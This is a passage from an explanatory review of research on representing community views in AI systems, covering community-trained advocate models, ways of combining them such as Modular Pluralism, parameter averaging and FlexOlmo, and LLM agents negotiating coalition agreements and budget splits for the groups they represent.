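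The classifiers trained on one community scored higher than those trained on all 15 together, but the gap was small for the best classifier (0.74 against 0.73) and larger for logistic regression, a simpler one (0.69 against 0.65). The local classifiers did better even though each had only about 4,000 training comments, compared with about 60,000 for the global one. A likely reason is that communities reward different things. Polite and supportive language predicted approval in advice communities and disapproval in gaming ones. Goyal and colleagues made this comparison only for classifiers, which resemble reward models more than advocate models, so it doesn't show that a local language model would argue a community's case better.

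The best evidence for prompting comes from *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave GPT-4.1 the demographic details and 258 survey answers of each of 1,271 Baltimore-area residents, and had it predict answers to 22 questions from the next year's survey. They registered the predictions before anyone had answered, so the model couldn't have memorised the results. They also tested two fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1. The table shows how closely each version's ranking of the questions matched the real ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

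| Questions ranked by | Prompt only | Fine-tuned on 2025 survey | Fine-tuned on 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Spread of answers | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Gap between city and county | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Gap between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Gap between full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Gap between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.54 |

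Fine-tuning clearly helped only with the spread. The last row is hard to interpret, because conservatives and liberals differed little on these mostly local questions, and even two random halves of the real respondents matched at only 0.35. A model can also rank answers well and still get the percentages wrong. For example, the prompted model predicted that 85% of residents walk a few times a week, when 16% do.

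Detail in the prompt helps in other settings too. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested models on 6,919 Reddit communities and found that raw conversations in the prompt worked better than a summary, which worked better than basic information about the community. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) reports that extra information helps steer models that play politicians, though a centre-left lean remains. However, unlike most farmers, politicians probably appear in the models' original training data.

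A short prompt can work if the base model has already learned enough about a community. In *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty* (2025), one sentence telling a model to write as a Russian military blogger produced answers that experts judged appropriate to that community. But *AlignSurvey* (2025) reports that small models fine-tuned on survey data were 10 to 15 percentage points more accurate than strong baselines such as GPT-4o. *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025) found that explicit prompts added only a little once a model had been fine-tuned.

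The union could reasonably start with a long prompt containing resolutions, helpline transcripts and members' survey answers, since a prompt is cheap and easy to correct. Fine-tuning seems more useful for capturing unwritten norms and the spread of opinion. Newer models may make prompting more competitive with fine-tuning, since every prompted model in these comparisons is now out of date. But newer models aren't always better at this task. In VASTU, for example, GPT-5-mini did worse than the older GPT-4o.

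### Testing more than the average answer

A model can give the right average and still misrepresent how much a group disagrees. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures this with the probability that two independent answers to the same question match. If farmers split 60 to 40 in favor of stating doses, the probability is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. For a model that favors stating them 90% of the time, it is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Dividing the model's figure by the group's gives 1.58, and any ratio above 1 means the model's answers are too uniform.

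Before training, three of the four small models that Skobelev and colleagues tested had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on three large opinion surveys. After training on about 3,000 examples, each consisting of one person's answer to one question, all four had typical ratios within 10% of 1. Very small training sets could move the ratio further from 1. On one survey, a model's ratio started close to 1 and rose to 2.22 before it fell back toward 1.

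If 300 union members each answered ten questions, they would supply 3,000 examples, though the study drew its examples from a whole survey population rather than one group. The ratio also can't detect when a model reverses a group's opinion. A model that reversed the farmers' split, putting 40% in favour of doses and 60% against, would still score a perfect 1, so the union would also need to check which side the model puts in the majority.

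Another test is whether answers to different questions vary together as they do among real people. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of getting a small model to represent groups such as Germans and older people. One trained a separate adapter on each group's Reddit posts, and the other named the group in a prompt to the same base model. On single questions from the World Values Survey, the adapters came closer to the real answers for eight of the ten groups. The paper also examined which questions' average answers rose and fell together from one group to another. The match with the human pattern was 0.16 for prompts and 0.09 for adapters, compared with 0.999 between two random halves of the real respondents.

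This failure matters for an advocate because negotiation depends on how positions relate to each other. The union's model could correctly represent that farmers want doses and dislike record-keeping, yet propose a trade between the two that hardly any farmer would accept.

### Members who leave no trace

CommunityLM's data left out about three quarters of the users in the original sample because they fitted neither party's definition, including those who followed politicians from both. The researchers had already excluded people who seldom tweeted, and they dropped very short tweets. Both models rated the politician Andrew Yang highly, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the kind of people who use Twitter. Williams and colleagues found that their adapters represented older people and Middle Eastern respondents less well, and they suspect a similar problem with Reddit, whose users are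 mostly young.

More training on the same kind of text won't capture the views of people who never wrote any. The union could instead choose members at random, including those who never attend a meeting, and pay them to judge answers. Jiang and colleagues similarly call their model "no substitute for deeper engagement with a community".

Lin and Wei found that accuracy fell for communities with few subscribers, which is a further difficulty for small groups. But a group's size may matter less than how much text it has and how consistent that text is. *ParliaBench* (2025) fine-tuned models on UK parliamentary speeches and reported that how well they matched a party depended mainly on whether the party had plenty of data and a coherent ideology.

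Models also fit some groups better than others before the groups train them. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) measures, in bits, how poorly a model predicts a party's texts. For one version of Gemma 3, Portuguese manifesto texts averaged 155 bits for Chega, the party furthest to the right, and between 126 and 136 for the other eight parties. Equal training doesn't necessarily close such gaps. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, models initially matched Democrats better than Republicans, and the gap roughly doubled after the same amount of DPO for both.

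Views can also change after a group collects its data. Jiang and colleagues assigned people to parties by whom they followed in February 2022, but trained on tweets from 2019 and early 2020, so the tweets of anyone who switched parties in between would be in the wrong corpus. The problem may be small over a single year. Bafna and colleagues ranked 44 questions that appeared in both the 2025 and 2026 surveys by average answer, and the two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

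A pesticide scandal could change farmers' minds in a week. Their union could add a new resolution to its retrieval store the day it passed, but a preference-trained model would still tend to argue for the old position until someone retrained it.

In all of these studies, researchers chose the training data. Jiang and colleagues decided who counted as a Republican, and Van Mulders and colleagues describe no role for the Flemish parties in making the models. None of the studies tests a model that a real group trained itself and submitted to a pool. A union would know which helpline calls are typical better than any outside researcher could, but it could also leave out the calls that contradict its leadership.

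## Combining the models into one answer

Once the three organisations have submitted their models, the regulator needs a way to combine them. *Modular Pluralism*, a 2024 paper by Shangbin Feng and colleagues, pairs one large language model with a pool of small community models. Much of the later work builds on this design or competes with it. Feng and colleagues made six community models by fine-tuning copies of Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and on social media posts with the same leanings.

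Each of the six community models writes a comment on the user's question. The large model can use these comments in three ways, one for each kind of pluralism. For Overton pluralism, it writes one response from all six comments. For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best fits the requested perspective and bases its response on it. For distributional pluralism, it answers the same multiple-choice question six times, with a different comment in the prompt each time, and the combiner averages the six sets of probabilities.

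None of this requires access to the large model's parameters, so a regulator could use a commercial model. Feng and colleagues estimate that six community models would add about 10% to the computation used by a model with 405 billion parameters.

### Three comments, one average

The averaging rule is

*d* = Σ *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ,

where *d*ᵢ is the set of probabilities the large model gives after reading comment *i*, and the weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1.

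Suppose the farmhand who has breathed in pesticide asks how many of his neighbour's tablets to take. The chatbot could state the dose, state it with a warning and a referral, or only refer him to a clinician. The table shows invented probabilities of the large model giving each reply after it has read each organisation's comment.

| Comment in the prompt | Dose | Dose, warning and referral | Referral only |
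|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers' union | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Patients' association | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Civil-liberties group | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Average, equal weights | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Average, weighted by membership | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Feng and colleagues use equal weights by default. With three groups of 200,000, 100,000 and 3,000 members, weighting by membership instead cuts the weight of the smallest, the civil-liberties group, from a third to 1%.

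The regulator still has to turn the average into a rule. If the chatbot draws its answers at random from the equal-weight average, two farmhands with the same question can get different advice. If it always gives the most likely answer, it states the dose with no warning, although 60% of the probability is on the two more cautious answers. The average also leaves out second choices. The patients' association might accept a dose with a warning but find a dose without one intolerable, and the probabilities of 0.35 and 0.10 don't show that.

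A strong preference in the large model itself can also distort the average, and this is harder to notice. Suppose the model is inclined to refer everyone to a clinician, and the three comments only move its probabilities to (0.20, 0.20, 0.60), (0.05, 0.15, 0.80) and (0.11, 0.25, 0.64). The average is then (0.12, 0.20, 0.68), which looks like a consensus for referral even though two of the three groups wanted the farmhand to get the dose. A regulator could check for this by asking the question with no comment in the prompt and measuring how far each comment moves the probabilities.

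Averaging also gives each group a reason to exaggerate. Wu and Bodhwani point out that no choice of weights can represent a group that has no model in the pool. They add that population weights reflect how common a view is only if the groups divide the population sensibly. For instance, a farmer who belonged to both the union and the patients' association would count twice.

### Results on six large models

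Feng and colleagues tested the design with six large models: three sizes of LLaMA2, LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. They compared it with each large model alone, the same model prompted for diverse values, and a version that consulted only one community model.

The first test used 3,132 situations, such as "taking down 4chan", each with a list of relevant values, such as free speech. Another language model checked whether any sentence in a response implied each value. Adding the community models raised the share of values covered by 68.5% on average. The share rose from 17% to 29% for LLaMA2-13B and from 19% to 36% for the 70-billion-parameter version. It fell from 17% to 15% for the smallest LLaMA2, which suggests that a combiner has to be fairly capable before extra comments help it. Five human annotators also compared 100 pairs of responses and more often judged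 those from Modular Pluralism to reflect a range of values.

In the steering test, the large model classified whether a given value supports an action, opposes it or could do either. LLaMA2-13B scored 33% alone, no better than guessing, and 56% with the community models. GPT-3.5 improved from 54% to 69%. Gains were smaller when the models predicted how American demographic groups answered survey questions (53% to 56% for GPT-3.5). In that task, gains were largest for groups defined by political party, probably because the community models had been trained on political texts.

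To test the averaging rule, Feng and colleagues measured the distance between the combined probabilities and real survey answers from several countries. The distance is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. It fell by 14.9% on average, with the largest improvement for the United States (25.8%) and the smallest for Nigeria (9.3%). This is unsurprising, since the community models were trained mostly on American news and posts. In one case, the version of LLaMA2-13B without alignment training, combining the models increased the distance for Nigeria from 0.274 to 0.296, while the distance for the United States fell from 0.283 to 0.217.

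Some of the improvement could come from the averaging itself. Aligned chat models tend to be too sure of one answer, and averaging several confident answers that disagree gives a flatter distribution, which looks more like a divided public whether or not the comments were accurate. Feng and colleagues checked this by measuring entropy, which is higher when the probabilities are more spread out. On a US survey, GPT-3.5's entropy rose from 0.40 to 0.71. But the entropy of the unaligned model they paired with it hardly changed, and that model's fit to the national surveys improved too, so flattening is only part of the explanation.

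The researchers then added one community model, trained on descriptions of either Asian or African cultural norms. The Asian model reduced the distance for Japan and India by 5.2% on average, and the African model reduced it for Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7%, with little effect on other countries. This is probably the strongest result for using a pool, since a missing group could join without anyone retraining the other models. The gains are modest, though, and a single model represents a whole continent only crudely.

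Adding models to the pool can also make some results worse. A pool that mixed the political models with models for each continent did better on most tests but worse on the survey of American groups. The political models were still in that pool, so the large model may have picked the wrong comment more often from the larger set. Picking is easy with three organisations and known labels, but a request to answer "as a rural patient" could reasonably go to either the union's model or the patients' association's. The comment from the model that wasn't picked would have no effect on the answer.

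### What the summary leaves out

The summary rule relies on the large model to pass on what the community models wrote. Feng and colleagues checked whether each comment implied at least one sentence of the final response, and on average 51.2% did. Comments from the social media models met this test more often than those from the news models (57.7% against 44.7%), and the researchers found no significant bias against left, centre or right.

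About half of the comments therefore left no detectable trace. The other half may be only partly reflected, because the test counts a comment as reflected if even one sentence of it survives. For example, if a comment from the patients' association's model requested a statement of uncertainty, a referral and a telephone number, it would count even if the summary included only the statement of uncertainty.

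The paper's example about closing the website 4chan shows how this happens. The summary includes one community model's warning that users would move to less visible places. It omits two points from another model, which mentioned that people had used the site to crowdsource help in natural disasters and argued that the authorities should decide through established legal procedures. The summary reads smoothly and gives no sign that anything is missing.

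The large model also adds material of its own. On average, 33.8% of the sentences in the final responses did not follow from any comment. Feng and colleagues see this partly as a strength, because the large model can fill gaps, and the stronger models both reflected more comments and added more of their own. This is a problem in a consultation, though it may be fine for a chatbot answering a member of the public. A third of the consultation text would be positions that no organisation had submitted, written as confidently as the rest.

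A regulator could require the combiner to cite the comment each sentence is based on. The regulator could also rerun the summary without one group's comment. If removing a civil-liberties group's comment doesn't change the summary, that group has reason to complain.

### Later tests

The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024. Researchers have since retested the method, mostly on models of about the same age, and the results are much less favourable.

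*Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) used Modular Pluralism as a baseline for a new method, in which a language model invents six characters for each situation, such as a "Public Health Steward" who cares about collective wellbeing, and another model writes a comment for each character. Both methods combine the comments by the same rules, so they differ mainly in how the comments are produced, although the new method's comment-writing model was also newer than Modular Pluralism's Mistral-7B.

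On health questions, Modular Pluralism covered fewer values than the plain large model did for six of the seven models tested. With GPT-3.5, coverage was 18%, compared with 27% for the plain model. The invented characters did better than Modular Pluralism with all seven models, but better than the plain model with only five. In the steering tests, the plain model also predicted survey answers more accurately than Modular Pluralism in every case.

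On moral dilemmas, averaging answers with Modular Pluralism came closer to the target probabilities than any other method for all seven models. But the target for an ambiguous dilemma is 50–50, which suits a method that averages conflicting answers. On opinion polls, where the target is how people in a country answered, the invented characters came closer than Modular Pluralism every time.

Zhong and colleagues also reran the original tests with LLaMA2-13B. The invented characters covered 30.0% of values and Modular Pluralism 22.2%. This comparison is shaky because Feng and colleagues had reported 29.4% for Modular Pluralism with the same large model on almost exactly the same situations, a score that nearly eliminates the characters' advantage. It isn't clear why the two Modular Pluralism scores differ, but the gap shows how much these scores depend on details of the setup.

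The health questions came from *VITAL*, a benchmark by Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025). Their results suggest that the large model loses values when it combines the comments. The six comments together covered 48% of the relevant values, but the final answers covered only 15–25%, a loss of roughly half to two-thirds. Shetty and colleagues attribute this loss to weak summarising and a tendency to favor comments in certain positions in the prompt. If position matters that much, the order in which the regulator pastes in the three comments could affect the result, so the regulator should at least vary the order.

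Some values were missing even before the summary. For the situation of donating a kidney with only one left, no community model mentioned autonomy or religious belief. These models had been trained on political news and posts, so a better-informed model, such as one trained by a patients' association, might raise them. The summary would still have to include its points.

Shetty and colleagues tested eight chat models, and with all of them, adding a sentence to the prompt that asked the model to reflect diverse values covered more values than Modular Pluralism did. Part of the difference comes from the measure, which checks each sentence for values and so favours longer answers. GPT-3.5 wrote about 12 sentences when prompted this way and 5 when it summarised comments. Modular Pluralism did better against prompting when people compared the answers directly than when GPT-4 did, but it still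 had no clear lead.

*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also beat Modular Pluralism on the health benchmark with all seven models. It pushes one model's internal calculations toward six values in turn, chosen from a fixed list of 31 that includes tradition and fairness. The paper's scores for Modular Pluralism on the original tests match those of Zhong and colleagues to the decimal, so they don't appear to come from a second independent rerun. All three of these later papers share two authors, Anudeex Shetty and Usman Naseem, so a result from an unconnected team would be stronger evidence than a fourth from the same one.

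A good prompt or a set of invented characters is probably a cheaper way to get a variety of views, but the union would then have no model of its own to correct. It is still unclear whether current models summarise more faithfully. Feng and colleagues found that coverage rose with size in the LLaMA2 models they tested, but Shetty and colleagues found no gain from size.

### Averaging the parameters

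Modular Pluralism has to run several models for each question, which *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* criticises as slow and complicated. A regulator could instead combine the models into one beforehand by averaging their parameters.

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, start with one pre-trained model and fine-tune a separate copy of it for each of *N* reward models. They then take a weighted average of the copies:

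θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λ_Nθ_N,

where θᵢ is the full set of parameters of copy *i* and the weights λᵢ add up to 1. If every group has trained a low-rank adapter on the same base, its version of a table is *W* + *B*ᵢ*A*ᵢ, and the average is *W* + Σ λᵢ*B*ᵢ*A*ᵢ. The regulator only has to add up the weighted adapters, and the result is a single model that costs no more to run than the original.

There is no obvious reason why this should work. A model's answers don't change in proportion to its parameters, so the midpoint between two good models could be a bad one. Rame and colleagues assume that for every reward *R*ₖ,

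*R*ₖ(Σ λᵢθᵢ) ≥ Σ λᵢ*R*ₖ(θᵢ).

The averaged model scores at least as high as the average of the separate models' scores. Suppose the farmers' reward model gives the union's model 8 points and the patients' model 3, while the patients' reward model gives the same two models 2 and 9. An equal average of the two models would then have to score at least 5.5 with each group.

The assumption is reasonable if all the copies start from the same pre-trained model and don't move far from it. It fails for models trained from scratch. A regulator that wanted to average parameters would therefore have to make all three organisations use the same base model, despite the risk of a shared bias.

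Rame and colleagues also assume that the mixtures are the best available compromises, meaning that no other model they could have trained would improve one score without lowering another. They tested this on LLaMA-7B by comparing the mixtures with models trained separately for each weighting of two rewards. For news summaries, one reward measured completeness and the other factual accuracy. The mixtures gave a similar range of compromises, slightly worse on news summaries and slightly better on summaries of Reddit posts. A regulator using this method could try fifty sets of weights without further training, publish how the chatbot would answer with each, and then choose.

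The main weakness of this evidence is that completeness and accuracy aren't really opposed. In several of the other language tests, including the one that mixed four models, all the reward models scored whether an answer was adequate. Farmers and patients may want opposite things, and averaging could then cancel out much of their training. For example, a parameter might have a value of 0.50 in the base model, and the union's training might raise it by 0.08, the patients' association's lower it by 0.06 and the civil-liberties group's raise it by 0.01. The equal average is 0.51, close to where it started. If this happened throughout the model, the merged version would return to the base model's answers about doses while appearing to be a compromise.

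*Model soups need only one ingredient (2026)* reports evidence of this problem in image classifiers, where merging worked when the changes from fine-tuning pointed in similar directions and failed when they conflicted. Zheng and colleagues had a related reason for pushing their model toward one value at a time. Combining several pushes in one response made it unstable and diluted each value.

Some merging methods resolve conflicts by keeping the changes on one side and discarding the rest. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models (2026)* describes one called TIES, which keeps the dominant direction of change for each parameter. In the example, the increases total 0.09 and the decrease is 0.06, so TIES would discard the patients' change and average the other two, giving 0.545. TIES could discard the patients' association's changes to millions of parameters in this way, and nobody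 could tell from the parameters what the association had lost.

*MAPES* (2026) criticizes such methods for measuring the size of a change but not whether it improves the model's answers by a given group's standards. Its alternative estimates which direction would increase preference for each value and gives more weight to changes in that direction. When the groups' directions cancel exactly, the method follows the stronger preference.

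Parameter averaging produces no comments that an outsider could compare with the result. The union would have to test the merged model by scoring its answers with the farmers' reward model or showing them to members. If the score had dropped to the base model's level, the union would know that averaging had cancelled the effect of its training, but not which of the other groups' models had caused this.

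### Modules that a group can withdraw

A third approach keeps each group's parameters separate inside one larger model. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) developed it in *FlexOlmo* for organisations such as hospitals that want to contribute to a model without sharing their data.

Each layer of an ordinary language model contains a feedforward network, a block of calculations that all text passes through. FlexOlmo places several blocks side by side in each layer, one trained on public data and one for each data owner. A component called the router chooses a few of them for each piece of text, *x*, and adds up their outputs:

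*y* = Σ *p*ᵢ(*x*) *M*ᵢ(*x*),

where *M*ᵢ is block *i* and *p*ᵢ is the share that the router gives it.

An owner makes its module by adding a copy of the public block to each layer of the public model and training only the copies on its own data. Every owner trains alongside the same frozen public blocks, so the modules learn to work with those blocks and, indirectly, with each other. Each module also has a list of numbers that starts as a summary of what the owner's documents are about, and the router compares the current text with these lists. The operator can withdraw a group without retraining by deleting its module and list.

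Shi and colleagues built a version with a public module and seven modules for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational texts, maths and Reddit. It used four of the eight modules at a time. Over 31 tasks, it scored 41% higher than the public model on average and 10% higher than the best earlier merging method. A smaller trial, with modules for maths, code and educational texts, compared this approach with the two kinds of averaging.

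| Model | Average score | Maths score |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 | 8.1 |
| Model trained further on maths only | 42.5 | 50.4 |
| Equal average of parameters | 39.6 | 17.5 |
| Weighted average of output probabilities | 43.4 | 21.2 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 50.7 |

Both kinds of averaging lost more than half of the maths model's ability, while FlexOlmo kept all of it. The maths and code models had trained on very different data, which probably left them too dissimilar to average well. Averaging may not affect opinions the way it affects mathematical skill, but a group whose texts are unlike everyone else's has reason to worry that it would weaken what their model learned.

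Withdrawal worked as intended. When Shi and colleagues removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed on unrelated tasks. Privacy protection worked less well. They gave the model the openings of 10,000 maths documents and checked whether it could reproduce the rest. It nearly reproduced 0.7% of them, compared with 0.1% for a public model that had never seen them. At that rate, a model trained on a union's 10,000 helpline transcripts would nearly reproduce about 70. Shi and colleagues recommend training on sensitive data with a method that has formal privacy guarantees.

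The router is the part of this combiner that can leave a group out, because it chooses modules by how closely the text resembles each owner's documents, not by whose interests are at stake. The farmhand's question mentions pesticide and tablets, so the router would probably choose the union's module and perhaps the patients' association's. The civil-liberties group cares about his refusal to give his name, but it trained its module on texts about surveillance and records, and his question may not contain any words that would lead the router to choose that module.

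The design also favors the public module. The router starts with a small bias against each owner's module, and Shi and colleagues observed that it used the public module often. A regulator could at least log the router's choices and publish how often it used each group's module.

All of FlexOlmo's tests measured knowledge and skills, where a better module is one that is right more often. Nobody has tested it with modules that disagree about what a chatbot should do. The router resets each module's share for each piece of text, so an answer could conceivably start with the union's position and end with the patients' association's.

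In all of these designs, each group's model contributes without information about the other groups' preferences, so the union's model can't offer to accept a warning label if the patients' association accepts the dose.

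## Models that negotiate and deliberate for those they represent

Negotiation can find deals that averaging misses, because each side can give up something it cares little about to get something it wants. For example, the farmers' union might value a stated dose at +6 and a compulsory warning at −1, while the patients' association values the dose at −3 and the warning at +5. They would disagree if they voted on each measure separately, but as a package the measures are worth +5 to the union and +2 to the association, so both should accept. To find that package, their models have to convey how much each measure matters, respond to offers and identify what they may concede.

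Three recent projects had models do something like this. Van Mulders and colleagues trained models on Flemish party manifestos and had them negotiate a government programme. The other two projects, by Anthis and colleagues and by Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) in *HABERMOLT*, are further from the regulator's situation. Their agents represented individuals, not groups, and were ordinary models that were given instructions but not trained to represent anyone.

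### Three parties and a broker

The parties were N-VA (the largest), the centrist CD&V and the liberal Open Vld. They formed the Flemish government after the 2019 election, so the researchers could compare the simulated agreement with the one the parties signed.

The party models negotiate through a broker based on the Belgian *formateur*, the politician who leads coalition talks. In each of 22 policy areas, the parties state their positions, the broker drafts an agreement, and the draft goes through four rounds of discussion. Each party's model is instructed to name its "red lines", point out shared aims and suggest compromises. The broker receives an index of each party's voting power and judges when the parties have reached a balanced consensus.

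The broker was N-VA's own model, instructed to act as a neutral, realistic go-between, because by convention the largest party supplies the formateur. There was also a practical reason, which was that in early tests a broker without party training favored moderate parties, even when it had the voting-power index. Van Mulders and colleagues mention this in a single sentence without figures, so the strength of the effect is unclear. Still, it is some evidence that an off-the-shelf model, which a regulator would probably choose as a neutral chair, could pull every deal toward the middle.

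Their solution would be hard to get accepted in the medical consultation, because the patients' association would not want the union's model to draft the rules. The regulator could instead run the negotiation three times, with a different organisation's model as broker each time, and see which provisions end up in the rules every time.

### Tracing a clause to its source

To find out who had shaped the agreement, the researchers gave another model, Qwen3.6, the manifesto passages, the parties' opening statements and the final agreement. Qwen3.6 traced each provision in the agreement to a source and gave it one of five labels. It also checked whether the provision appeared in the real 2019 agreement. The table pools 2,629 provisions from three runs of the whole negotiation.

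| Label | Origin of the provision | Share of provisions | Points for the party | Absent from the real agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | In a manifesto, and kept intact | 43.7% | 3 | 47.2% |
| Diluted | In a manifesto, but weakened | 13.7% | 2 | 53.2% |
| Synthesized | Combines competing manifesto passages | 13.7% | 1 | 41.1% |
| Pipeline artifact | First appears in an opening statement | 6.8% | 0 | 59.2% |
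| Orphan | First appears in the final agreement | 22.1% | 0 | 75.4% |

A guarantee against forced school mergers, for instance, comes almost word for word from N-VA's manifesto. A target of spending 1.15% of national product on education has no source in any manifesto or opening statement.

The opening statements help show whether a provision weakened before or during bargaining. If the union's resolution demands a stated dose but its model opens by requesting only "clear guidance", the model has understated the union's demand, and the union would want to retrain it. If the model requests the dose but the final text says only "clear guidance", the union has made a concession, and it might want to change the model's negotiating instructions.

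The 22% of provisions that are orphans would be a serious problem in a real consultation. In an agreement of 50 rules, about 11 would have emerged during the negotiation without a source, and another three or so would come from something a model made up in its opening statement. A regulator could at least use the labels to strike out such rules or send them back to the organisations for approval.

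### Who won, and was it realistic?

Adding up each party's points gives its share of influence. N-VA had 40.0%, CD&V 31.8% and Open Vld 28.2%, and the parties ranked in this order in all three runs. Their shares of the coalition's seats were 50.0%, 27.1% and 22.9%, so each party's influence fell between an equal third and its share of seats. About three quarters of N-VA's points came from provisions that were kept intact, while Open Vld relied more on combined provisions.

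N-VA may have won because it had the most voting power, which the broker knew, or because its own model was the broker. Van Mulders and colleagues leave tests with other brokers to future work, so their results can't separate the two explanations. The score also counts a clause on animal welfare as much as one on education, and the 3, 2 and 1 points indicate only an order, so a party could win the two clauses it cared about most and still appear to have lost.

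Of the simulated provisions, 9.9% were fully present in the real agreement, 35.9% were partly present and 54.2% were absent. Education provisions matched most often, with 75% at least partly present, and finance and budget provisions least often, with 28%. Most of the absent material was invented detail, but some provisions contradicted the real agreement. One would have strengthened Unia, a public body that the real agreement winds down.

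The 46% match, which includes partial matches, is hard to judge because there is no baseline. Gemma 3, the base model, dates from 2025, so its training data may include accounts of the 2019 agreement. A single model given all three manifestos and asked to write a plausible programme, with no negotiation, might also match the agreement just as well.

An older study gives some reason to suspect that it would. In *Modelling Political Coalition Negotiations Using LLM-based Agents*, Moghimifar, Li and colleagues (2024) used prompted agents to negotiate for pairs of parties in six European countries. The agents had up to three rounds on each manifesto statement, in which they could support it, oppose it, reword it or give way on something else in exchange. The researchers then checked how well the result predicted whether the statement was in the real coalition agreement, partly in it or not in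 it. With GPT-3.5, the negotiating agents averaged 46.5 out of 100 across the twelve parties. The same model averaged 45.7 when it guessed without negotiating. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and trained party models may bargain more realistically, but Van Mulders and colleagues would need to compare theirs with a run without negotiation to show that they do.

Qwen3.6 also produced all the labels, and no human expert checked a sample. But the provisions with a traceable source matched the real agreement more often than the invented ones, as one would expect if the labels were roughly right.

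### Agents that agree too easily

Anthis and colleagues first ran 1,000 discussions in which five agents, each representing a simulated person, wrote a policy of three to ten rules for governing "swarms" of AI agents that work together. A separate model, the Policy Writer, redrafted the policy after every round and could end the discussion after the fifth. It did so every time, because the agents already agreed.

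The policies they agreed on were general enough to please nearly everyone, represented or not, so this is less of a success than it looks. Of the simulated people, 90% found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy, but 69% also found it in a policy by a group they had no part in. A rule that humans must approve some kinds of action appeared in 916 of the 1,000 policies. Similarly, the three organisations' models could agree in minutes that a medical chatbot should "give appropriate safety information" without making the farmhand any better off.

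The researchers therefore switched to a task that forces a choice. The agents had to divide 100% of a budget among four priorities. On AI and privacy, for example, these were consent, limits on government surveillance, using less personal data, and paying people for their data. If a person wants shares *p*₁ to *p*₄ and the group settles on *g*₁ to *g*₄, the similarity between them is

100 − ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ|.

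If a person wants 60, 20, 10 and 10 and the group settles on 40, 30, 20 and 10, the differences add up to 40, so the similarity is 80. Agents have had more influence when the people they represent end up with higher similarity.

### What gave an agent influence

The main experiment ran 5,947 such discussions, again with simulated people. The researchers randomly varied how long each agent's messages were, how cooperative and analytical the agent was, whether it stated its person's preferred percentages, when it spoke and which model it ran on. Agents had more influence if they wrote more, cooperated less, stated the percentages or spoke later in the round. Arguing more analytically made no significant difference.

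A second experiment, with 6,000 discussions, used only Google's Gemini models and found the same pattern, along with the sizes of the effects. The table's figures for message length and cooperativeness extend the reported average effects (0.36 points per ten words and 0.34 points per step on a ten-point scale) over the full range.

| Difference between agents | Gain in similarity (points) |
|---|---|
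| Taking part, compared with another group's result on the same topic | 6.2 |
| Aiming for 100 words per message instead of 5 | about 3.4 |
| Cooperativeness of 1 out of 10 instead of 10 | about 3.1 |
| Stating the person's exact percentages | 2.5 |
| Exaggerating those percentages | 2.1 |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.8 |
| Most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.3 |

None of these effects is large on a 100-point scale, but a talkative agent's advantage over a terse one was more than half the 6.2 points gained by having an agent in the discussion at all. Two organisations with equally good arguments could get noticeably different results if one told its model to write at length.

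Agents that inflated their person's percentages had slightly less influence than agents that stated the true ones. The difference was significant in the main experiment but too small to be sure of in the Gemini experiment. This is mildly reassuring, though the tactic was crude. Agents were instructed to wait for the first draft and then, for instance, demand 100% for a priority that their person wanted at 60%. The Policy Writer may have discounted such demands, which a formula that averages numbers could not do.

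Speaking late is probably an advantage because the fifth speaker has read four messages and writes just before the Policy Writer redrafts. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, found something similar in two-sided debates on moral and political questions. When one model spoke after the other in each round, the judge, also a model, significantly favored the second speaker. In their other format, both models wrote each round's message without seeing the opponent's. A regulator could have advocate models write this way too, at no extra cost.

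Differences between the underlying models are harder to remove. In the main experiment, which used models from five companies, agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least, with GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in between. Studies of commercial bargaining have found similar gaps. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that how the gains were split in simulated supply-chain deals varied markedly with the company that made the model. Weaker models were also about ten times as likely as stronger ones to accept deals that left their own side worse off. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buyers with weaker agents paid roughly 2% more. If the patients' association can afford only a small model, it may have less influence for reasons unrelated to its members' views.

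### What people thought of their agents

In their last experiment, Anthis and colleagues replaced one simulated person with a real one. As mentioned at the start, the 746 participants preferred taking part themselves to having an agent, and preferred having an agent to a single AI. The researchers recruited them to match the US population on age, gender, race and party, and each person tried the three procedures in random order, on three different topics.

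In the paper's main result, based on a questionnaire participants filled in after each procedure, agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between using the single AI and taking part in person. The figure was about 58% on the final side-by-side ratings and about 40% on ratings given during the discussions. The size of the improvement therefore depends on the measure, although the three procedures ranked in the same order on all three.

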